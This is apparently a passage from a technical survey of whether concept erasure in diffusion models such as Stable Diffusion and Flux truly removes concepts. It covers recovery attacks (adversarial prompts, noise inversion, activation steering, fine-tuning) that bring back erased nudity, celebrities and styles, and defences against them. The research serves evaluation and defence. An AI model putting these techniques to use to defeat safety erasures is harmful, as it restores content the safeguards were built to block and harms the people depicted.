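Each weight w_i can be positive or negative. Someone who wants an image of a zebra from a model from which zebras have been erased might add the effects of "horse" and "black and white stripes". An erasure that preserves related concepts leaves these two available, so better preservation can make this recovery easier.

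### Avoidance or destruction?

These attacks show that an erasure can fail, but they say little about what the edit did to the model. Lu and colleagues tried to find out by supplying other things than text. Their distinction between avoidance and destruction corresponds to the two factors in Bayes' rule:

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the probability that the model generates picture x without any prompt, and P(c | x) represents the influence of the prompt c. Avoidance mainly changes P(c | x), while destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of the target. If a method only makes the model avoid cats, steering it towards them by some means other than the prompt should bring them back. The choice of means should matter much less if the method has made cats improbable in general.

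With their seven methods and 13 concepts, they generated more than 100,000 pictures and tested the erased models in several ways:

- **Word searches.** Textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, as described above.
- **Inpainting.** The erased model receives a picture of the target with the middle masked out and has to fill the gap.
- **A half-finished picture.** The original model carries out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model does the rest.
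- **Added noise.** The program injects more random noise than usual at every step, so that generation can wander away from its normal path. The prompt simply names the target.
- **Classifier guidance.** A small separate network learns to recognise the target in half-formed pictures. At each step, the program nudges the picture in the direction that raises this network's confidence:

z_t ← z_t + s · σ_t · ∇log p(target | z_t)

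The number s sets the strength of the nudge, and σ_t scales it to the current noise level.

The table gives classifier accuracy on the target for six of the methods. Its last column gives accuracy on unrelated concepts, which was about 78% before any erasure.

| Method | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Classifier guidance | Guidance and noise | Unrelated concepts |
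|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task vectors | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 52.2% |

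UCE looks like a clear case of avoidance. Ordinary prompts produced the target 4.4% of the time, but a learned vector raised this to 71.2%, close to the unmodified model's level. Extra noise alone, with the erased name still in the prompt, raised it to 21.9%. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that UCE and ESD leave the concept in the model and only weakly steer away from it.

Gradient ascent is at the other extreme. It resisted almost everything, as one would expect from its design, and STEREO came close to it.

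Resistance to one attack does not reliably predict resistance to another. RECE and gradient ascent look about equally robust to UnlearnDiffAtk (7.2% and 6.5%), but textual inversion recovered the target from RECE nearly 100 times as often as from gradient ascent. Task vectors resisted textual inversion, but classifier guidance recovered the target 30.2% of the time. STEREO resisted each of these attacks but failed when the researchers combined guidance with noise.

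Inpainting is less informative because the visible border already contains part of the church or parachute, which may be enough for the classifier. Lu and colleagues found accuracies between 61.7% and 69.1% for all six methods, including gradient ascent. Classifier guidance also adds outside information, because the extra network has learned what the target looks like.

The researchers also saved each model at increasing strengths of erasure and prompted it with the target concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, pictures in Van Gogh's style degraded gradually, whereas with ESD the model switched abruptly to a wide variety of other pictures. This difference is consistent with the idea that ESD diverts the prompt, though it is harder to measure than the recovery rates.

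### Resistance costs other abilities

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the erasure methods that best preserved unrelated concepts also left the erased concept easiest to recover. UCE, ESD-x, RECE and ESD-u all kept accuracy on unrelated concepts above 70%, but textual inversion recovered the erased concept in 31.8% to 71.2% of cases. With task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent, textual inversion succeeded in less than 7% of cases, but accuracy on unrelated concepts fell to between 52% and 60%.

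The models in the second group draw everything badly, which may explain part of their apparent robustness but can't explain all of it. After gradient ascent, a model's accuracy on unrelated concepts was still about two thirds of the original level. If the target had been damaged no more than everything else, textual inversion should have recovered it in nearly half of the pictures, but it did so in only 0.6%. So gradient ascent damaged the target specifically, and did a good deal of general damage as well.

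The trade-off between resisting recovery and preserving other concepts is not strict. ESD-u allowed about half as much recovery as ESD-x (31.8% compared with 65.9%) and lost only one more percentage point on unrelated concepts. A better method could combine strong resistance with good preservation, but none of the seven tested here did. ScissorHands fits the same pattern, since it resisted RECORD but damaged image quality.

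### Starting from the right noise

A deterministic program always produces the same picture from the same starting noise and prompt. Image editors use a procedure called inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards from a finished picture to find starting noise that regenerates it. A tester can apply inversion to a picture of the erased concept.

In tests by Weng and colleagues, this was the most effective input. With an empty prompt, the target came back in more than 92% of pictures for all three erasure methods, including Receler, which had resisted adversarial prompts. The rate stayed above 50% even when the prompt named the target, which is the case the edits are designed for. TINA, from 2026, also uses an empty prompt and improves the inversion with optimisation.

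Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, asked how unusual the required noise is. Any picture might be reachable from some bizarre starting point that random sampling would never produce. They inverted pictures of six concepts in models from nine erasure methods, then did the same with ordinary photographs that did not contain the target. Their measure compares how far the two groups of starting points are from typical random noise:

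d = distance of the target's starting points / distance of the ordinary photographs' starting points

Both distances are calculated from the likelihood of each starting point. A ratio of 1 means that the target's starting noise is no less likely than that of other images, while an effective erasure should give a high ratio. The highest was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD. Many of the other ratios were close to that of the unmodified model, and the regenerated pictures closely matched the originals.

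They also found that many different noise inputs can produce nearly the same picture. They began from a series of unrelated pictures, and each time obtained different noise from which an ESD model generated almost the same Van Gogh.

Users may still never come across an erased concept by chance. The noise for Stable Diffusion contains 16,384 numbers, so any particular pattern has practically no chance of coming up, even if it is as likely as any other. The test shows that the edited models can still turn plausible noise into the target. However, the more of the picture was already in the noise, the weaker any such test is as proof of hidden knowledge.

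Weng and colleagues propose a defence called IRECE. Partway through generation, IRECE uses attention maps to find the part of the picture corresponding to the target's name and replaces it with fresh noise. This cut the recovery rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. But IRECE is an extra step in the program, so users could switch it off, as they could with Stable Diffusion's first safety filter.

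### Putting back what the edit weakened

The last kind of test acts on the denoiser's internal activity, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Beerens and colleagues had already compared this activity in original and erased models. When a RECORD prompt brought back Van Gogh's style, activity in the middle of the denoiser was about as far from the original model's Van Gogh activity as it would have been for a picture of a sports car. When they used the artist's name and the style did not appear, the activity was much closer to the original. Overall similarity to the original model's activity is evidently a poor sign of whether the style will appear.

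In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with a method they call SAE-Audit. They first find the activity that an erasure has weakened, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features, few of which are active at a time. They then add that activity back while the erased model generates an image, and check whether the erased concept returns.

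The procedure compares pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as the same street scene with a cat and with a dog. It keeps only cases in which the original model draws the cat and the erased model does not. It then picks the three places in the denoiser, out of 38, where the original model's activity responds most to the change of word. A sparse autoencoder at each place learns its features from the original model alone, and each feature i gets a score:

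score_i = (|μ_i| / s_i) · (1 − R_i)

μ_i is the average difference that "cat" makes to the feature in the original model, and s_i is how much that difference varies between scenes. R_i is the share of the difference that survives in the erased model. A high score therefore goes to a feature that responded reliably to cats before the erasure and responds little afterwards.

The ten best features at each place, 30 in all, give a direction v, which the program adds to the activity h at every step:

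h_new = h + α · v

The direction is the same for every prompt. The researchers chose the strength α on one group of scenes and measured recovery on another. As a control, they made a random direction by assigning the same values to randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector's scores were significantly higher than with the random direction and the success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher.

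Shi and colleagues tested 67 of the 78 combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts. The other 11 had too few usable pictures. They used two rules for choosing the three places, and the concept returned under at least one rule in 40 of the 67 combinations. The table shows success rates for the rule that worked better overall.

| | Objects | Nudity | Styles | Copyrighted characters and logos |
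|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 23 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Recovered under either rule | 21 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Average success rate with the selected features | 68% | 66% | 24% | 17% |
| Average success rate with random features | 4% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Average success rate with a dense direction | 20% | 18% | 37% | 4% |

After UCE erased cats, the better of the two runs brought them back in 76% of test pictures, and random features never did. Bicycles returned in every picture under four of the methods. Monet's style did not return under any method, and Pikachu returned in at most 25% of pictures. All five style recoveries were of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots. When the researchers gave their classifier "pointillism" as an alternative label for two of these cases, the results changed, so the model may have recovered dots in general more than Seurat's style.

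The sparse features mostly failed to restore the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, but the dense direction in the last row restored it. That direction is the average difference between activity with and without the target, with no selection of features. Beerens and colleagues also showed that textual inversion recovers Van Gogh's style from almost any erased model. The sparse features' failure is therefore not evidence that styles are easier to remove than objects. Styles may instead depend on activity spread over too many features for a set of 30 to capture.

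The success rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call the main results exploratory because they had looked at some of the test scenes while choosing their settings, and the count of 40 uses the better of two attempts at each combination. When they fixed the settings for cats and UCE and generated new pictures, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 for random features. That difference of about 15 points is real, but it is far below 76% and would have missed their 20-point threshold.

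Some of the recovered pictures are also odd. The detector can respond to cat fur without a cat, and several of the recovered bicycles were repeated frames that crowded out the person in the prompt. By an automatic measure, 31 of the 40 recoveries kept the overall scene. In a small sample for cats erased with UCE, three human raters found a recognisable cat in the right setting in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

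The added direction comes from the original model, and it can make a cat appear even when the prompt doesn't mention one. The researchers therefore say only that an erased model still responds to such directions, and leave open how much information about the target it retained. Adding another concept's direction recovered the target in only 4% of cases, so the content of the direction matters. An added-noise test like the one in Lu and colleagues' work also recovered it in 4% of cases, with one attempt per picture, which suggests that extra noise works poorly outside the conditions of the original experiment.

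### Flux and other newer models

There is less evidence for Flux, and attacks that rely on individual words transfer badly to it. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025) erased nudity from versions of Flux and tested several attacks on them. The basic form of Ring-A-Bell made little difference. It needs a direction in the text encoder's output that represents nudity, which is hard to find with T5's vectors.

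Their own measurements show that prompt attacks can bring back erased nudity in Flux, although they describe such attacks as generally ineffective on that model. UnlearnDiffAtk raised the share of nude pictures from 21% to 76% for one version of ESD, from 30% to 80% for MACE and from 29% to 83% for EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux. ConceptPrune, which disables selected neurons, was the most resistant method, but its share still rose from 10% to 64%. Reason2Attack, which has a language model rewrite the prompt, reached between 40% and 73% across the erased models.

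On the same 109 prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk also raised the share of nude pictures from the unmodified Flux, from 44% to 100%, so part of this increase has nothing to do with erasure. Many of the prompts evidently don't lead to nudity by themselves, and the attack adds it. It is fairer to say that the erased models still produced nudity when a prompt was optimised to produce it, though less often than the unmodified model.

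Results for other concepts varied. For everyday things such as soccer and cars, UnlearnDiffAtk raised recovery from 25% to 93% after EraseAnything. For Van Gogh's style, it raised recovery from 0% to only 8%, or 20% when counting pictures with Van Gogh among the classifier's top three predictions. Picasso's style came back in 74% of pictures after concept ablation and 10% after EraseAnything. The attack also took more than 20 minutes per prompt and often produced distorted pictures. Jiang and colleagues got mostly higher rates with their own attack, ReFlux, but it alters the model by training a small LoRA.

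SAE-Audit has had only a small trial on Flux. After English springer spaniels were erased, the selected features brought the dog back in 11 of 48 pictures, and random features did so in 8 of 48. This difference could easily be due to chance.

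## Does an erased concept return when the model is trained further?

Further training often brings an erased concept back, even when the new pictures don't show it. Some people restore the concept on purpose by training the model on pictures of it. Users can also restore it by accident when they fine-tune the model for another purpose. The accidental cases are better evidence of whether the erasure removed the concept, because a model can't learn a concept from pictures that don't contain it.

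### Restoring a concept on purpose

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tried to restore ten objects and five painters' styles to models edited with ESD and UCE. They used two kinds of fine-tuning. The first is ESD in reverse, which trains the model towards the target instead of away from it:

desired prediction = ε(z_t, a, t) + γ · [ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, ∅, t)]

Here c is the target's prompt, such as "a photo of a church", a is a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building", and γ sets the strength. Training took about 200 steps.

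The second method is DreamBooth, which people normally use to add a subject of their own to a model. Training ties a few pictures of the subject to a rare word, and an additional loss on pictures of a general class, such as dogs, limits the damage to everything else. Liu and Zhang ran it for 500 steps but don't state how many pictures they used. On one consumer graphics card, restoring cassette players took about four minutes with DreamBooth and six with reversed ESD.

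| Average accuracy on ten objects | Model edited with ESD | Model edited with UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |

Reversed ESD undid ESD completely. It worked unevenly against UCE, restoring French horns to 99% but tench, a kind of fish, to only 4.5%. Golf balls, one of the ten objects, don't belong in the UCE average because UCE had left them at 68.5%, and DreamBooth then lowered them to 15%.

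The paper doesn't make clear which model supplies the predictions in the formula for reversed ESD, so the result can be interpreted in two ways. If the erased model supplies them, it must still contain enough information about churches to generate them again. If the original model supplies them, the training may simply copy the ability back into the erased model.

The style results are harder to use as evidence. ESD lowered the average CLIP similarity between images and a description of the style from 0.22 to 0.09, and reversed ESD brought it back to 0.22. DreamBooth reportedly raised it to 0.67, and to 0.97 for Caravaggio. An unmodified model usually scores about 0.3 on ordinary captions, so the DreamBooth scores probably reflect something other than a better match with the text.

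Restoration can be even quicker for nudity. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which 20 training steps on explicit pictures largely restored a model's ability to produce them.

### Training on something else

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, studied the accidental case, which they call concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned each model on pictures from the same domain that left out the target. There were four tasks:

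- **Celebrities.** They erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on 250 generated pictures of ten others, including Amy Winehouse and George Takei. A face classifier checked the results.
- **A copyrighted character.** They erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on characters such as Gandalf and Daffy Duck. A vision-language model judged whether Iron Man had returned.
- **Objects.** They erased automobiles, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on five pictures each of subjects such as trout, bees and roses.
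- **Unsafe content.** They erased hate, violence, harassment and self-harm and fine-tuned with prompts that had never produced a picture rated inappropriate.

The researchers fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps. They trained a LoRA for every method except UCE, where they trained all the weights because a LoRA had not restored the target. The table shows how often the target appeared before and after fine-tuning.

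| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0% → 10.0% | 0% → 35.5% | – |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0% → 36.7% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| ScissorHands | 7.5% → 89.3% | 0% → 13.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 0% → 10.0% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
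| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 0% → 0% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

The clearest example is EraseDiff, which erased the three objects almost perfectly before training on a few dozen pictures of other things almost completely reversed the erasure. Some of the other cells are less informative because the first erasure had barely worked, as with SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to generate usable images. The Iron Man figures come from few pictures and have wide margins of error.

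Much less training can still bring back erased concepts. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, training for 20 steps on the 250 pictures brought them back 12% of the time, and training for 1,000 steps on only 50 pictures brought them back 16% of the time.

The researchers also erased growing numbers of celebrities and objects. With ESD, more of the erased concepts returned as the number grew, but the number made no noticeable difference with the other six methods. The researchers could not run this test on characters because erasing more than one badly damaged the rest.

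Fine-tuning sometimes made an erased object appear in response to prompts for something else, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence. For example, after fine-tuning, a model from which MACE had erased automobiles produced a car for the prompt "a photo of an airplane". This was rare, and at most 0.8% of 2,000 prompts for other objects produced an erased object that had not appeared before the fine-tuning. SDD had the highest rate, and EraseDiff, ScissorHands and SalUn had no cases. UCE had a few, although prompts for the erased objects themselves had not brought them back.

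George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, ran an independent test with stricter control over the fine-tuning images. They generated these with a different model, Stable Diffusion 3, and used a classifier to discard any that contained the erased concept. They then trained the models that had undergone erasure on ten subjects in turn, starting with those closest to the erased concept. When that concept was golf balls, the subjects ranged from golf clubs to a piano keyboard.

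Fine-tuning again brought back concepts that ESD had erased, with golf balls rising from 0% to 54% of pictures and dogs from 18% to 100%. UCE kept golf balls (1% to 11%), dogs (0% to 5%) and Pikachu (0% to 2%) mostly erased. It did badly on styles, mainly because it had not erased them properly. Van Gogh's style still appeared in 31% of pictures before any fine-tuning.

George and colleagues seem to judge erasure methods too leniently on nudity. They count a concept as revived only if both classifier accuracy and the CLIP score pass a threshold. They therefore class Receler and MACE as resistant, even though detected nudity rose from 0% to 61% with Receler and from 16% to 70% with MACE.

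A user may not notice any of this. *SPQR* (2025) describes a "silent safety failure", in which fine-tuning makes a model better at the user's task while its safeguards weaken.

### Why would unrelated pictures matter?

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation using a much simpler model, which replaces the denoiser with a single matrix W and estimates the noise in a noisy picture x_t as W·x_t. As before, x_t = α_t·x₀ + σ_t·ε, and training reduces the average of ‖W·x_t − ε‖².

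The forgotten concept corresponds to a set of directions C in the space of pictures, and P_C is the projection onto them. The proof assumes perfect erasure, meaning that P_C·W = 0, so the output of the matrix W has no component in these directions.

The gradients from fine-tuning span another set of directions, S. Unless S and C are exactly perpendicular, part of each update falls into C, and the weights that the erasure had set to zero start to change again. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two sets of directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular by chance. The paper puts a lower limit on the part of the gradient that falls into C:

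‖P_C·∇L‖ ≥ 2σ_t · √γ, where γ is the smallest eigenvalue of P_S·P_C·P_S

A second result is that if the fine-tuning pictures vary little along the forgotten directions, the loss is flatter there, and a small gradient can change the weights a lot.

This limit doesn't prove Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The smallest eigenvalue measures the overlap in the direction where it is weakest. If even one direction in S is perpendicular to C, then γ is zero, and the inequality guarantees only that the gradient's size is at least zero, which is true of any gradient.

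A direct calculation gives a stronger result with a different meaning. The full gradient is 2(W·Σ_t − σ_t·I), where Σ_t is the average of x_t·x_tᵀ and I is the identity matrix. Projecting it onto C and using P_C·W = 0 leaves

P_C·∇L = −2σ_t · P_C

This is never zero while there is noise, and it doesn't depend on the pictures or on any overlap. Noise has a component in every direction, so training on any pictures teaches the matrix to predict noise along C. If the new pictures contain nothing along C, the matrix learns to treat anything there as noise and remove it, which is not the same as learning to draw the concept. The linear model helps explain why further training changes the erased weights, but it doesn't explain why a particular celebrity's face comes back. The researchers leave open whether the analysis extends to real networks.

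Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a condition that applies to real networks too. If g_new is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and g_erase that of the erasure loss, a small step of size η changes the erasure loss by about

−η · (g_new · g_erase)

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, this is positive, and learning the new subject weakens the erasure. (The paper prints the condition with the opposite sign, which doesn't fit the usual definition of a loss.)

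Whether and when an erased concept returns also seems to depend on which weights the erasure changed. In tests by Aladawi and colleagues, golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after the first 50 fine-tuning pictures, while those erased with ESD-x returned only at the fourth of ten stages. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage with ESD-u and not at all with ESD-x. The researchers point out that ESD-u, unlike ESD-x, changes the same weights as ordinary fine-tuning.

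### The ranking changes with the attack

A method that resists one way of recovering an erased concept may not resist another. UCE was among the weakest methods when testers searched for a new word vector, but it is among the strongest against further training. Prompt searches rarely recovered objects erased by ScissorHands, but fine-tuning on about 40 pictures of unrelated things brought them back almost every time. AdvUnlearn trains against adversarial prompts, yet in tests by Li, Gu and colleagues, 200 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary user pictures raised its rate of sexual images from 1.8% to 29.8%, close to the unmodified model's 36.0%.

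UCE's unusual profile may come from the way it edits the model. It gives the target's word vector c a new output in the cross-attention matrices. Fine-tuning on a prompt that contains another word, with vector d, changes such a matrix by a multiple of g·dᵀ, where g depends on the new pictures. The output for c then shifts by a multiple of g·(dᵀc). This shift is small if the two words have little in common, and it isn't especially likely to point towards the old output. But a search for word vectors doesn't need to reverse the edit.

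Suriyakumar and colleagues erased celebrities with UCE, then fine-tuned only the model's cross-attention layers. The celebrities appeared less than 1% of the time afterward. However, UCE is much less effective at preventing the return of nudity, which doesn't depend on a single word.

### Making an erasure last

ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues, includes future fine-tuning in the erasure itself:

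minimise L_harm(θ) + α·R(θ) + β·[L_harm(θ_FT) − L_harm(θ)]

L_harm is low when the model predicts noise badly on explicit pictures, as in gradient ascent, and R keeps its other predictions close to the original's. The last term penalises whatever harm returns when the weights θ become θ_FT through simulated fine-tuning. Calculating its gradient exactly would mean tracing every step of that fine-tuning. ResAlign instead treats θ_FT as the best solution near θ:

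θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L_FT(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

where L_FT is the ordinary training loss on the new pictures and γ controls how far the weights may move. The method also varies the simulated pictures, learning rates and numbers of steps, so that the protection doesn't fit only one kind of user.

A model treated with ResAlign produced sexual images for 0.1% of the test prompts. This rose to 1.9% after fine-tuning on one harmless dataset and 6.9% after another, while the rates for ESD after the same fine-tuning were 16.6% and 22.1%. Image quality fell only slightly. Most of the benefit came from varying the simulated data, since without that variation the rate after fine-tuning on the first dataset was 18.3%.

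Aladawi and colleagues add a short round of training after the erasure. They record the denoiser's activity for concepts that resemble the target, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls, and block weight updates along the main directions of that activity. Van Gogh's style then stayed just below the 30% threshold they use to count a concept as returned, and golf balls erased with ESD-u came back at the fourth stage instead of the first. The block applies only to the provider's own training, and users can still change the weights in any direction, although Aladawi and colleagues describe the method as a guarantee.

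A third method, SHACE, comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues. It concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each do their own matching of queries and keys. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on subjects such as a cat and a backpack and looked for heads whose output hardly changed. One part of the score compares the main directions of a head's output before fine-tuning, U₀, with those at a later step, U_s:

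similarity = ‖U₀ᵀ·U_s‖² / r

There are r = 8 directions, and a similarity of 1 means they have not moved. The score is also higher for heads whose output keeps the same strength.

When models were fine-tuned after erasure, these stable heads ended up closer to their original behaviour than other heads did, so an erasure stored in them may be lost. SHACE freezes the 30 most stable heads and trains the rest with an objective like ESD's, using several prompts and generated pictures of the target.

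In the main test, each erased model was fine-tuned for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, using DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion, another common way to add a subject. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with ordinary prompts, then with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Target and method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun, ESD | 2% / 20% | 24% / 51% | 6% / 60% | 10% / 46% |
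| Gun, UCE | 8% / 36% | 10% / 48% | 10% / 42% | 14% / 56% |
| Gun, ResAlign | 4% / 36% | 8% / 56% | 4% / 36% | 8% / 34% |
| Gun, SHACE | 0% / 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 18% | 2% / 22% |
| Nudity, ESD | 44% / 76% | 50% / 91% | 57% / 87% | 34% / 76% |
| Nudity, UCE | 28% / 86% | 54% / 89% | 53% / 90% | 58% / 89% |
| Nudity, ResAlign | 12% / 38% | 14% / 38% | 14% / 40% | 12% / 40% |
| Nudity, SHACE | 2% / 14% | 6% / 26% | 4% / 26% | 2% / 32% |
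| Van Gogh, ESD | 2% / 16% | 8% / 26% | 6% / 26% | 10% / 28% |
| Van Gogh, UCE | 2% / 28% | 2% / 26% | 6% / 30% | 4% / 30% |
| Van Gogh, ResAlign | 8% / 16% | 10% / 18% | 8% / 22% | 8% / 20% |
| Van Gogh, SHACE | 0% / 10% | 4% / 20% | 6% / 20% | 0% / 20% |

SHACE has the lowest or joint lowest rate in nearly every column, and the model can still learn the dog. Most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so small differences are weak evidence. SHACE's advantage over ESD and UCE on nudity is too large to be explained by the small sample.

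The evidence for the theory behind SHACE is weaker than the evidence that it works. With no heads frozen, guns returned in 34% of pictures after DreamBooth fine-tuning. Freezing the 30 most stable heads cut this to 6%, but freezing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones cut it to 4%. Choosing stable heads helped only against adversarial prompts, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16%, compared with 42% for random heads. Most of that difference existed before the fine-tuning.

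None of these methods reliably prevents someone from restoring an erased concept by training the model on it. Li, Xiong and colleagues say SHACE offers no general guarantee against this. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect protection may be impossible, because a pretrained model can learn the erased concept again as if it were new. In their tests, when explicit pictures made up at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data, models treated with most of the older methods produced sexual images almost as often as the unmodified model. Models treated with ResAlign did so much less often, but their rate also rose with the share of explicit pictures.

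## Does recovery prove that the concept was never removed?

Recovery alone doesn't prove that the concept was never removed, because the attack may have supplied it. A tester who fits a word vector to pictures of cats puts information about cats into that vector. If the erased model then draws a cat, some of the information it used may have come from the vector rather than the model's weights.

Most recovery attacks have this problem to some degree. The half-finished pictures that Lu and colleagues used came from the original model. Shi and colleagues also took their directions from the original model, and they accept that an erased model might build the target out of what they supplied. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used a similar test to argue that most unlearning methods only suppress information, so the same doubt applies to its conclusion. Even prompt searches aren't fully independent,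 since several use the original model's predictions as a guide (*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*).

The attacks differ greatly in how much information they can supply. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so a prompt of 64 tokens carries at most

64 · log₂(49,000) ≈ 1,000 bits

or about 125 bytes. A word vector for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 adjustable numbers, and the starting noise has 16,384. In 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues optimised only the starting noise, left the prompt unchanged, and brought erased concepts back about 70% of the time across nine erased models. That is a high rate, but the noise has room for a great deal of the picture. On the other hand, a short message can be enough if the model knows the parts.

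### The control that would settle it

The best way to test whether a model kept an erased concept, such as cats, is to run the same attack on a model that never learned it. The second model should have the same design and training, except that its training data contained no pictures of cats. If the attack produces cats from this model just as easily, then producing them from the erased model is no evidence of retained knowledge. If the attack works only on the erased model, that model must have kept something.

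For attacks that train the model, the comparison can be written as a ratio:

relearning cost = effort to restore the concept in the erased model / effort to teach it to a model that never had it

The effort can be measured in pictures, training steps or hours of computing, as long as both models have to reach the same success rate. In an invented example, a model that has never seen a cat needs 400 training steps before 80% of its attempts are recognisable cats. An erased model that gets there in 20 steps has a ratio of 0.05, so it had probably kept most of what it needed. One that takes 380 steps has a ratio of 0.95 and learns cats only slightly faster than the model that has never seen one.

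The ratio can also exceed 1 if an erasure makes a concept harder to learn than it would be for a fresh model. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found something similar in language models. Gradient ascent left them much worse at predicting the unwanted material than an "oracle" standing in for a model retrained without it. A model that resists recovery may therefore be damaged in a way that a model without the knowledge would not be.

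Training a second Stable Diffusion for every concept would be very expensive, so researchers have mostly used substitutes for this control.

### Word vectors for unfamiliar characters

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Concept Inversion, included two small controls to test whether textual inversion can produce something that a model has never learned.

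They first tried textual inversion with film characters on the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. In LAION-5B, the collection its training data came from, they found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for the last two. They then trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving the zeros out of one training set. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them.

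These controls support the study's main result. Textual inversion had raised average classifier accuracy on ten erased objects from 9.9% to 57.9% across seven erasure methods. If a word vector does badly with unfamiliar subjects, much of that increase probably comes from knowledge that the erased models had kept. But Pham and colleagues show only example pictures for the controls, without success rates, so it is unclear how much of the 57.9% came from the vector itself.

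Failed attacks can be ambiguous too. In a few cases no vector brought the concept back, but some of those models also produced poor images for unrelated prompts.

### A model that had hardly seen a painting

Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger control in *Opt-In Art*. They trained a text-to-image model almost entirely on photographs and then tested whether it could learn an artist's style.

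They began with a large set of captioned photographs and removed those whose captions contained words such as "painting" or "sculpture". Then they removed images that CLIP rated as similar to such terms, which left 9.1 million. One of the researchers looked through 10,000 of these and found some kind of art in 71, mostly sculptures, compared with 315 in a sample from before the filtering. None was a painting, although a sample of that size can't rule out a couple of thousand paintings in the full set. They estimate that Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on more than 191 million images containing artwork.

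They also replaced CLIP's text encoder with BERT, a language model trained only on text. CLIP had been trained on pictures of art and might have passed on some of what it learned.

To teach the model a style, they trained a LoRA on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist, with this loss:

‖ε_new(z_t, c\*, t) − ε‖² + w · ‖ε_new(z_t, c, t) − ε_old(z_t, c, t)‖²

Here c is a caption describing the painting's content, and c\* is the same caption with "in the style of" and a made-up word added. The first term trains the model to produce the style. The second keeps the model's predictions the same when the prompt doesn't mention the style, and w sets the weight of this second term. Training took 1,000 steps.

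Across 17 artists, the adapted model scored 0.34 on an automatic measure of similarity to the artist's paintings, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. Ren and colleagues also collected 2,242 judgements from 42 people, who saw three works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. The participants preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. In a separate test of restyling existing pictures, the adapted art-free model did about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter. The artist Alan Kenny, who had let the researchers train on 11 of his works, recognised his style in the results but found the compositions weak.

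A model can learn a style from about 20 paintings even if it has seen almost no art before. This makes some of the fine-tuning evidence that concepts were never removed much weaker. When Liu and Zhang used DreamBooth to restore a painter's style to an erased model, the new pictures might have been enough to teach the style from scratch. A useful relearning test has to use so little training that a model without the knowledge would fail.

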